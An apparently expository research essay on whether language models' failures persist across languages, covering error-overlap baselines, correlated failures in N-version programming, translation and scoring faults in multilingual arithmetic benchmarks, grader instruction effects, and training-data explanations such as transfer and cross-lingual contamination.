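The table includes Jaccard similarity on correct answers because some researchers use it, including Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *SWORD*. They took 500 facts from the public database Wikidata, made four false versions of each, and asked five models in eight languages whether each statement was true. For every pair of languages, they divided the number of statements a model judged correctly in both by the number it judged correctly in at least one. This measures shared success, and it can be fairly high even when the two languages share no errors. In the table, it is 0.40 for one such pair.

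Jaccard similarity also depends heavily on the model's scores in each language. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 56% of one kind of false statement in German but only 29% in Korean. Even if it had been right in German on every statement it got right in Korean, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of correct answers could not have exceeded 0.53. Park and colleagues found that European and East Asian languages formed separate blocks for this model on false statements, and part of that pattern follows from the scores alone.

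They also noticed that Qwen3-14B was biased towards answering "False". It looked stable across languages on false statements, but it accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean. A model that always answered "False" would get every false statement right and every true one wrong. Its failures would be the same in all eight languages, but we couldn't tell from them which facts it knew.

### Hard items fail everywhere

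Nine shared errors is the right baseline only if all items are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 items are hard and fail 90% of the time in either language, while the other 80 fail 15% of the time. Each language still has 18 + 12 = 30 errors on average. But the expected number of shared errors is now

20 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 16.2 + 1.8 = 18

The two languages fail independently within the hard items and within the easy ones. Yet this count would look like strong evidence of a common defect against a baseline of 9, since the languages would rarely share more than 13 errors if all items were equally difficult. The discrepancy is much larger with eight languages. About 8.6 items should fail in all eight (20 × 0.9⁸), whereas the expected number with equal difficulty is 0.007.

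Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, in the hope that the programs won't fail together. (The method was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes new experiments now that language models write programs cheaply.) Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programmers and one input, all chosen at random,

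Pr(both programs fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive unless nearly all inputs are equally difficult, so even programs written entirely separately will tend to fail on the same inputs. In the example with hard and easy items, θ has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, which gives 0.3² + 0.09 = 0.18, or 18 items in 100.

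The variance matters even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, getting below that rate took seventeen programs.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran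 all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

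About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, or that common misconceptions are more likely to survive testing. They doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

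The experiment also shows that the same mistake needn't produce the same failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests. Of two programs with the 180-degree fault, one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed. Their error overlap was therefore 1, but their Jaccard similarity was only 0.16. A language model could wrongly add successive percentages in both English and Bengali and still fail rather different items, because other features of each item determine whether the mistake affects the answer.

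### What difficulty leaves open

Calling an item difficult means only that the model tends to fail on it, and a common defect may be the reason it does. The 20 hard items might be ambiguous or unusually long. They might also be the only ones with successive discounts, in which case a defect in handling discounts would make them hard. So the 18 shared errors are consistent with a common defect but don't establish one.

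An evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the failures under investigation, such as how often people miss each item. The evaluator could then compare languages on items of similar difficulty and check whether shared errors still exceed the expected number. Park and colleagues partly do this. They grade each fact by the number of languages in which a model accepts the true statement, and then look at the false versions. But both results come from the same model, so a gap in its knowledge of that fact would still count as difficulty.

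Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, used error overlap differently, as further evidence that training on many languages hadn't given their models a new understanding of word meaning. They trained models to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the errors of models trained on many languages overlapped with those of models trained on one. Their conclusion may be right, but people averaged only 80% on one of the datasets, so some of the overlap probably comes from items that are hard for anyone.

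### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

Because of floor effects, agreement between two languages means little when a model fails almost every item. If it fails 95 of 100 items in each language, between 90 and 95 of the errors must coincide, and about 90 would coincide by chance. An evaluator who finds that 95% of the errors overlap has therefore learned almost nothing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is 25% accuracy, and a model that guesses blindly in two languages will fail about 56 of 100 items in both.

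In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) compared how twelve models fail at arithmetic problems in eleven languages. One model missed 184 of 185 items. The four models with less than 10% accuracy produced almost half of all the failures, so Beesetty also reported some figures without those models.

Leading models now make too few errors on school arithmetic to give a stable estimate of agreement between languages. The three models that Peter and colleagues tested on 250 corrected questions made at most five errors in any language. Two sets of five errors would share 0.1 questions on average by chance, so even one shared error is noteworthy. With so few errors, it is more useful to read each question the models got wrong.

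### The same wrong answer

Same-answer agreement needs a baseline too. *MuBench* (2025) measures consistency across 61 languages as the proportion of questions on which a model makes the same choice in two languages, right or wrong. A model that is 95% accurate in both languages must make the same choice on at least 90% of the questions, and *MuBench* found that more accurate models are more consistent.

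Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use a version of kappa that allows for accuracy. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and C answer options,

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (C − 1)

The first term covers questions that the model gets right in both languages, and the second covers wrong answers that match by luck. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, two sets of answers to six three-option questions agree on five, all correct, and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's kappa on the answers is 0.71, and the adjusted measure is 0.43 (Mishra and colleagues give 0.45 because their example leaves out the second term). Kappa and the adjusted measure are both well above zero, even though the wrong answers to the only question both sets miss are different. For persistent failures, it is therefore clearer to count how many of the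 shared errors have the same wrong answer. If each question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, a third of the shared errors would match by luck.

Mishra and colleagues applied their measure to eight small open models in 20 languages. The models mostly agreed more with themselves across languages than with other models in the same language. Difficulty common to all models can't explain this pattern, but a model's tendency to choose a particular option could.

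Luck is a much less plausible explanation when the model writes its own answer, because two unrelated slips would hardly ever both lead to $55. But a matching answer may still come from a mistake that the question makes likely, as it did for the students who forgot the 180-degree case.

### The same mistake

Even the same wrong answer can have different causes. The model might arrive at $55 in English by adding the percentages and in German by misreading the problem. To find out, an evaluator has to classify the errors in the model's written reasoning, which is less reliable than checking answers.

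Beesetty investigated one type of error, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' answers, and native speakers of all eleven languages judged 179 of them. The grader and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. But they agreed on whether a wrong answer showed this type of error in only 51% of cases, when 46% would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.09).

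The category was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.64 with the second group once it had the same instructions as the humans. But half of the failures showed signs of more than one type of error, and the original procedure assigned each failure to the first type that fitted. The same type made up between 26% and 76% of failures, depending on the order in which the procedure tried the types. One type of error may therefore seem to dominate in every language because of the classification procedure.

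Errors can also differ in kind between languages. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), all of DeepSeek-R1-8B's mistakes in judging depression stayed within the correct level of severity in English, but only 23% did in Bengali. A shared defect might still contribute to the errors in both languages, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared written reasoning in seven languages and found considerable differences even when both answers were correct. On their scale of similarity between steps, where unrelated sentences score about 0 and translations about 1, six models averaged between 0.50 and 0.63. Rewording alone explains some of the difference, so they also compared the models' reasoning on paraphrased English questions. The reasoning agreed more closely between two English versions than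 between an English version and one in another language. They did not test whether wrong answers follow the same pattern, and they point out that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind it. Different explanations for $55 are therefore some evidence of different mistakes, but they don't prove it.

### How many tests are eight languages?

An evaluator who runs every item in every language with every prompt can estimate how much each of them contributes to the variation in the results:

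total variance = items + languages + prompts + combinations of these + run-to-run variation

In the example with hard and easy items, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Differences between items account for 0.09 of this. Languages contribute nothing, because both have the same error rate. The remaining 0.12 comes from items that the model fails in one language but not the other, either because of the language or because its answers vary from run to run. Only repeated runs in the same language can separate these two causes. A large contribution from items suggests that failures persist across languages. If combinations of item and language contribute a lot instead, that suggests separate weaknesses.

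The items' share of the variance, 0.09 ÷ 0.21 = 0.43, is also the correlation r between results in two languages. It determines how much information additional languages provide. The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller than that of one result, but correlation reduces this benefit. The number of independent results that would give an equally precise average is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

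With r = 0.43, eight languages count as 2 independent languages. With r = 0.6, they count as about 1.5, and even an unlimited number would count as less than 1.7. This is close to the earlier result for correlated failures, although that result was about the strength of evidence and this one is about the precision of an average.

The formula assumes that all pairs of languages are equally correlated, which is unlikely. Xu and colleagues found that questions chosen to expose a weakness in Chinese, Japanese or Korean also caused large drops in the other two, but smaller drops in European languages. Eight languages from one family therefore provide less information than eight from different families. Test items can be correlated too. Beesetty analysed 2,316 results but points out that they came from only eight problem structures, varied by changing the numbers and the language.

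Some reasoning models may reason in one language even when the questions are in several. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told models to reason in the language of the question. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never did so in Arabic, and behaved similarly in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Shafique and Marchisio think it reverted to English, its dominant language. If so, a failure that appears in all five languages may come from the same English reasoning.

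The correlation may also change with difficulty. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of reasoning in Swahili fell from 90% on easy Swahili problems to 2% on medium ones, while accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. An estimate of r from easy problems may therefore be too low for harder ones.

### Items that fail everywhere

Researchers also disagree about how to count an item that a model fails in every language. Sun and colleagues score it as consistent, just like an item that the model gets right in every language. Xu and colleagues exclude it because the model probably lacks the knowledge. They define a cross-lingual weakness as a question that a model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in at least one other language.

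In the example with 18 shared errors, their definition would keep the 12 items that the model fails only in Bengali. It would exclude the 18 that the model fails in both languages and the 12 that it fails only in English. This suits a search for language-specific weaknesses, but the resulting dataset can't show how common persistent failures are.

The study by Xu and colleagues also can't show how common language-specific failures are, because they had to search for them. Plain translations of their starting questions produced no qualifying items in the four languages for which they report this comparison. They then added irrelevant but plausible sentences and kept the versions that widened the gap between English and the other language. They report accuracy drops of more than 50%, but on questions selected for such drops. Some of the failures they exclude may also come from faulty test items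 rather than missing knowledge.

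## Can translation or scoring make a failure look universal?

A faulty test can create a false invariance across languages or a false difference between them. If the English version of the coat problem omits something, every translation omits it too, and a sound model seems to have a defect in all eight languages. If only the German translator leaves out "the reduced price", the same model may answer $55 in German and $60 in the other seven languages, so the defect seems specific to German. A faulty scoring rule can cause either error.

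### Why French looked hard

Peter and colleagues gave the original MGSM to eleven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the results seemed to show that the models were weaker in French. All eleven scored between 5.6 and 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English, and French was the worst language for five of them. One of those five was GPT-5, which scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. A shortage of French training text is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5 scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has less training text than French.

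When a weakness recurs in models from four companies, the cause may be the test they all took rather than something the models themselves share. This test had two kinds of fault.

Some questions were mistranslated, even though professionals had translated them, so a model that understood the German perfectly would get them wrong. In one English question, "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price, but the German version changed this to "each additional glass". A question about how many girls are not in the scouts became one about how many are. An orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon became one that costs "5 times less".

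The other fault was in the scoring program, which came from a widely used page on the data-science site Kaggle. It searched for the local word for "Answer", took the last number after it, deleted any commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. This works for English, but French uses the two marks differently, so a French reply of "2.000", meaning two thousand, counted as 2. Models also often answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't convert into the Arabic numerals used in the reference answers.

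Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and wrote a new scoring program. They also reported the effect of each repair separately, so readers can see how the two faults combined.

| Accuracy (%) | Original test | New scoring only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
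| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

The two repairs, which did not change the model, reduced GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

Gemini's Bengali score is a good example of overdetermination. The new translations and the new scoring each gained only 1.2 points alone but 8.4 together, so about 15 questions needed both. An evaluator who tried one repair at a time would have blamed the model for most of the deficit. The new translations may have led models to use Bengali numerals more often, which would also explain why Gemma 3 27B did slightly worse with the new translations and the old scoring.

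Some deficits remained after the repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open model, scored 99.6% in English but only 81.2% in Swahili, so its weakness in Swahili is probably real.

### Faults that every translation inherits

Of the 22 English questions that Peter and colleagues had to reword (8.8% of the test), one did not match its reference answer. In it, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Lylah must have earned about $30,769 before the raise, so the new combined total is about $99,077. The reference answer is $95,200, which is correct only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. A model that does the arithmetic correctly is therefore marked wrong in every language, as long as the translations are faithful.

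Most of the others were ambiguous. In one, a man makes a quilt with one block for each holiday he has taken. He has taken four a year since he was 23 and is now 34, and it isn't clear whether to count eleven years or twelve. Apart from the salary question, this was the one that most models got wrong. In another, the question is how many fish two children caught, and starfish are counted as fish.

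Most of these flaws did little harm because the models usually interpreted the questions as the author intended. GPT-5 made six errors on the 250 English questions before the rewording and one after it, so at most about a quarter of the 22 flaws caused an error. Even so, the flaws accounted for most of its English errors.

Translation errors are more common than this in machine-translated benchmarks. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate translation errors from errors in the English. They had language models mark errors in school, university and arithmetic questions, both in English and in commercial machine translations into EU languages. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the translations. A translation error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct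 answer, after controlling for errors in the English and for whether the model could solve the English question. Errors in the English had a smaller and less certain effect.

These are correlations, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer in another language. The automatic markers also often placed errors where professional translators did not. But another result from Thellmann and colleagues helps to explain the French case. When they estimated how the eight models would have scored without translation errors, the ranking hardly changed. Errors in a shared test seem to lower every model's score by about the same amount, so a bad translation would produce a deficit that recurs across models.

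### Repairing only what models fail

Peter and colleagues put each question to several models instead of checking every translation by hand. If most of the strong models failed, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the question again and check that the new version kept all the relevant facts. Then the models tried again. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English. This method is fast, but questions are changed only when models fail them, and the changes stop once the models succeed.

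If most strong models had real trouble with a sound question in Japanese, the procedure would have kept changing the question until the trouble went away. The near-perfect scores on the corrected test are therefore partly due to how it was corrected, and a real gap of a point or two could have disappeared along with the false ones. But this effect can't explain most of the improvement. The new scoring program raised GPT-5's French score by ten points without any change to the questions, and anyone who reads German can see that the question about the scouts asks for the wrong number.

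The procedure also misses faults that don't stop models from giving the expected answer. One German translation says "Thursday" where the English says "Tuesday", which strictly makes the question unanswerable. Most models inferred the intended meaning and answered as expected, so Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks in South-East Asian languages, has a check with the same limitation. It counts a task as solvable if any of nine runs succeeds, but a model can pass a task even when the translation is wrong.

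The remedy is to check some unflagged items too. For *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate questions about Indian government databases, and used an automatic quality score to flag the 408 most doubtful translations in five Indian languages. Native speakers then judged all of these, along with 200 randomly chosen unflagged translations per language. About 38% of the flagged translations had the wrong meaning, compared with about 5% of the randomly chosen unflagged ones. The score was clearly useful, but there were so many more unflagged translations that they contained an estimated 76–89% of all the errors in four of the five languages. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers also reviewed both the translations that failed an automatic audit and a random sample of those that passed.

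Another precaution is to use one model to help correct the test and then evaluate different models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 arithmetic problems in 15 languages, with names and numbers that a program can vary. Native speakers translated the problems with help from language models, and the team reviewed every problem that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. The team then tested only open models that had played no part in the translation. Considerable gaps between languages remained. The team estimates that a model with 32 billion weights does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Bad translation therefore doesn't explain every gap, at least for smaller models.

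Their scoring rule probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. They told the models to put the final answer in a box and counted replies without a readable answer as wrong, and use of the box fell from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi. But the gap also appeared earlier in the solutions, when models picked out the relevant numbers and worked through the intermediate steps. It was largest at the final answer, where mistakes in reasoning and format both count.

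### Twelve models and a missing clause

Beesetty's study of twelve models contains a more extreme case than the French one. Its arithmetic problems came from a benchmark machine-translated into eleven languages. In one round of two closely related problems, all twelve models scored 0% in both Bengali and Chinese, including three leading models that got more than 67% of all their problems right. In the other rounds, the twelve models averaged 30.6% in Chinese.

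The reference answer to the problem is 801 ÷ 900, or 89%. The 801 includes 702 puppies born to Ibrahim's dogs. In English, each of these dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots". Without that phrase, the 702 puppies aren't counted and the answer is 99 ÷ 900, or 11%, which is the answer the models gave in Bengali. The other seven translations kept the phrase.

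By the measures in the last section, the agreement in Bengali was about as strong as it could be. Every model failed, and the same wrong answer kept recurring. The failures did have a common cause, but it was in the test, since 11% was the right answer to the question the models received.

This fault then affected the study's account of how models reason. Claude Sonnet 5 was looking for an error that Beesetty calls Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a detail and then mishandles it. The grader found it in 27 of 32 sampled answers to these problems in Bengali and Chinese. One group of native speakers found it in only 4 of the same answers, and a second group found it in 8. One native speaker explained, without being asked, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots. Across the whole sample, the grader reported Compositional Collapse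 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Excluding the round that contained the faulty problems lowers this ratio to 1.17.

The order in which the procedure tried its categories also created a false invariance across models. Compositional Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tried first. When Beesetty swapped two of the tests, a different category was the most common in eleven of them.

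Beesetty's controls also show why the grader and the native speakers agreed so little about this category. The two groups of native speakers applied it consistently, so it wasn't too vague. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, could apply it too. When it received the native speakers' instructions, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers that could be compared. Since the model was the same, the original instructions must have caused most of the disagreement.

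The two sets of instructions differed in four ways, and Beesetty can't say which difference mattered most. The original instructions covered details that a model had "noticed or invented", asked for evidence of every type of failure, contained no worked example and told the grader to judge against the reference answer. That last instruction would have been particularly misleading for the puppies problem. The human agreement is also somewhat doubtful, because both groups saw the same example, which may have led them to read the category narrowly. Beesetty never ran the problems in English, so the study can't show which failures are related to language.

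### Text that reads like a translation

A translation can keep the meaning of a question and still change how hard it is. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020), the standard early demonstration, examined tests in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In English the two sentences often share words, and models can use this overlap as a shortcut. If a translator works on the sentences separately, the same English word may be translated as two different words, which makes the shortcut less useful even when both translations are accurate.

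Recent evidence suggests that the choice of translator also matters. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models trained to choose between fixed options. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. In all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, they did better on the language model's translation than on the human one, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% in the language model's translations and 94.1% in the human ones. In Tamil, the models scored 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation and 6.2 points lower on the language model's.

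Du and colleagues think language models translate more literally from the English than human translators do, and that the resulting text is easier for other models to process. The comparison can't rule out another explanation, which is that the human translations contain more mistakes, as MGSM's did. If Du and colleagues are right, a benchmark translated by a language model will make performance look more similar across languages than it is for the people who use them. Real weaknesses in Tamil will then be less visible, and the remaining failures will look more universal than they are.

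Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, set out why a single score can't settle the matter. They split the effect of translation into two parts:

score on the translated test − score on a natural version = gain from English cues + effect of distorted meaning

The second term is normally negative, so the two terms can cancel. If traces of English raise a model's score by five points and mistranslation lowers it by five, the test will look fair. Nobody can observe the natural version directly, so Lin and colleagues approximated it by having a language model rewrite translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese, keeping the content and answers unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on questions that originally had strong traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those with few.

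This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, since here a closer resemblance to English made questions harder. The two results could both be explained if the models in each study did better on text that a language model had written. Questions with few traces of English may have gained nothing because there was little to rewrite. Neither study tests this directly.

### When the prompt seems to matter

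Scoring rules can also make a model look sensitive to the wording of a prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, now mostly superseded, the same questions in twelve differently worded prompts. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without reading its reply. Under this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. This fell to 0.5 points when another language model read the full replies and judged whether they matched the reference answer.

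Rule-based scoring can also give stable results. For a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

They conclude that prompt wording has little effect on whether answers are correct. That is fair for average scores, but their own human markers found that marks on individual questions varied more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2 got the same mark under all twelve prompts on only 52% of the questions they sampled. Some of this variation is probably guessing by a small model. A model's average could stay nearly constant while the questions it fails change, so a stable average under rewording doesn't show that particular failures persist.

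A rigid scoring rule can also make a failure falsely appear to persist across prompts. If an evaluator had reworded the Bengali questions for Gemma 3 27B but kept the old scoring program, the program would have marked many correct answers wrong under every wording.

### What the checks miss

Re-scoring is the easiest check because an evaluator can apply a new rule to old replies without running the model again. It caught the scoring errors involving Bengali numerals and French thousands. But new rules can also fail. Peter and colleagues' replacement rule takes the last number in the reply, so it would still extract 40 from "The coat costs $60, so you save $40", and they point out that such cases are easy to construct. Better scoring also can't fix a reference answer that doesn't fit its question. In Beesetty's study, people and models agreed almost perfectly about which answers were correct,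 but they had all received 89% as the reference answer to the puppy question.

Comparing the numbers in different translations takes almost as little effort. Beesetty did this automatically and found a Chinese problem in which eight empty flats in each of five complexes had become complexes where every flat was empty, which changed the correct total from 40 to 500. The method also raised false alarms over Bengali numerals and Japanese fractions. It missed the error in the puppies problem, because the translation kept the number 13 and left out only the spots. Omissions like this may be common. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that about one in five of its translated science and mathematics questions has an error that could affect the answer, although native speakers have yet to confirm this. The translations most often left out the last sentence, which frequently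 contains the question itself and may not contain a number.

Back-translation means translating an item back into English and comparing the result with the original, which can expose gross errors. Lin and colleagues used it on 228 Chinese questions from a well-known benchmark and found two that were entirely different from their supposed English originals. Both had similarity scores below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is also convenient for people who can't read the target language. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for removing knowledge from models, used it instead of native speakers and acknowledges that unnatural wording may remain.

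Back-translation also adds errors when the text is translated back, and it gives predictable text higher scores. In four out of five languages in tests by Dawar and colleagues, machine translations of formulaic database questions came back closer to the original than professional human translations of ordinary prose did. Dawar and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that the machine translations were better. Back-translation was also no better than chance at detecting translations in which the translator's English instructions had leaked into the question, because these came back as fluent English with the right meaning.

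Native speakers can find errors that none of these methods detect, such as a Marathi question about sorghum that should have been about maize. But if their task is to compare a translation with the English, they may approve a faithful translation of a bad question. Thellmann and colleagues describe a science question that says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets". The German version repeats the mistake, and neither comparing the numbers in the two versions nor translating the German back into English would reveal it.

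Questions that native speakers write from scratch can't inherit such faults, but they no longer match the English questions. Lin and colleagues found that the Chinese model qwen-max scored 12.5 points higher on exam questions written in Chinese than on a translated benchmark. However, the two tests cover different subjects, so translation may not be the reason. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared seven pairs of native and translated tests and found that how well one can replace the other depends on their content, including how much of it is local.

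Losing matched questions matters less when the failure is persistent. An evaluator needs the same questions in both languages to measure a gap between English and Bengali, but not to check whether a model really adds successive discounts. For that, the evaluator can ask a Bengali teacher to write a few new problems and have a colleague solve them independently. If the model adds the percentages in those too, the wording of the English coat problem can't be the reason.

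## Can shared training data explain a failure that appears everywhere?

Suppose the Bengali teacher's new problems are sound, and the model adds the percentages in those too. The failure could come from training data rather than from a basic limit on how such models compute. The model's answers in all eight languages depend on the same body of training text, and models from different companies learn from much of that text. If models learned from it to add successive discounts, the failure could appear in every language and in many models.

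### Four routes from text to failure

Training text can produce a common failure by repetition, transfer, leakage or imitation.

Repetition means that the same mistake, or the same gap, appears in text in many languages. Shoppers in many countries may add successive discount percentages together, so German, Swahili and Bengali web pages could each contain that error. Or perhaps hardly any page in any language explains how to combine the discounts. A repeated mistake should lead to the same wrong answer in every language. A gap should leave the model to guess, so it would get the same items wrong but give varying answers, unless one wrong answer is especially plausible.

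In transfer, the model learns something in one language and uses it in others. A mistake that appears only in the English training text can therefore cause wrong answers in other languages, and those answers should match the English one. Correct information can transfer too, so transfer can also remove failures.

Leakage happens when test items and their answers get into the training text, perhaps in translation. It normally turns failures into successes. It would cause a persistent failure only if someone later changed the item. If the coat problem had leaked and an evaluator then raised the second discount from 25% to 30%, the right price would be $56, but the model might still give the original answer of $60 in all eight languages.

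In imitation, developers train one model on text that another model wrote. This can pass on mistakes, including odd ones that people rarely make. But a model that learned a mistake from another model's English answers would repeat it in Bengali only if the mistake transferred between languages.

| Route | Do the same items fail? | Are the wrong answers the same? | Does it cause a persistent failure? |
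|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of a mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition of a gap | Yes | About as often as guessing or a tempting option would produce | Yes |
| Transfer of a mistake | Yes, mainly in languages that the model links well to the original one | Yes | Yes, as far as the mistake transfers |
| Leakage | No, the same items succeed | Yes, if an evaluator has changed the item | Rarely |
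| Imitation | Yes, in both models | Yes, including unusual answers | Across models, but across languages only with transfer |

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) argues that matching wrong answers in two languages are better evidence of a shared representation than matching right ones, because the training data would otherwise need to contain the same error in both languages. This argument is persuasive for a strange mistake but less so for adding percentages, an error people could easily make in both languages.

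Matching wrong answers also seem to be common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 79.5% of the answers that were wrong but consistent across languages were the same specific wrong answer. That figure is high partly because the study had already selected those answers for consistency. A defect in processing would produce the same pattern as a mistake repeated in the training data. The answers alone can't show which one is the cause, but evidence about the training data might.

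### How often a fact occurs in the text

Most developers keep their training text private, but anyone can search the text behind OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked this model for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. To estimate how often each fact occurred, they counted the training documents that contained both of its parts, such as "France" and "Paris". Near the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

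A correlation that high probably describes groups of facts with similar counts. Frequency is less reliable for predicting whether the model will recall a single fact. Liu and colleagues chose a threshold for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact whose count reached it. This rule was right for 60% of the facts in Spanish, 84% in Greek and 82% in English. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success in English would have been almost as accurate.

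When the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too, so the facts it missed in English, about a fifth of the total, were also missed in almost every other language. An evaluator who saw only the answers might suspect a defect in the processing the model uses for all languages, and one who knew of the 0.93 correlation might assume that those facts were rare in the training text.

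Frequency accounts for few of the failures that occurred in nearly every language. The English rule predicted that the model would recall a fact with at least 108 matching documents, and it made about 215 errors. The model recalled a fact below the threshold in only seven of these, and missed a fact that reached the threshold in the other 200 or so. Liu and colleagues suggest that some facts need more exposure than others, or that the model was sensitive to the wording of the question. The count is also crude, since a document can mention France and Paris without stating that one is the capital of the other.

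The model also correctly recalled 384 facts in Catalan and 209 in Arabic that fell below the threshold for that language, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to transfer from English. Many of these facts, such as a country's continent, had few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them correctly. But guessing wouldn't explain why its activations for a question and the English version were more similar for these facts than for the rare facts it missed.

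Even so, transfer in such models seems too weak to carry most mistakes into every language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed every Persian sentence about the subjects of certain facts from the training data. Their small model still chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong. If mistakes transfer no better than facts, most errors found only in English text would not reach Persian, though larger models may transfer more.

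### When the test leaks in translation

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues trained two open models on translated test questions, one language at a time, and tested them in English. Training on Spanish translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, raised the English score of Llama 3 8B from 64% to 81%, while German translations raised it only to 65%. On a set of mathematics questions, training on any one of the seven languages raised the English score from 42% to more than 80%. But Korean translations of a science test lowered the English score from 61% to 46%, perhaps because the translations were poor.

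The usual checks for leaked benchmark items mostly missed training on translated questions. One check tests whether a model can reproduce the benchmark's wording. It easily detected models trained on the English questions, but models trained on translations reproduced even less of the English wording than models trained on neither.

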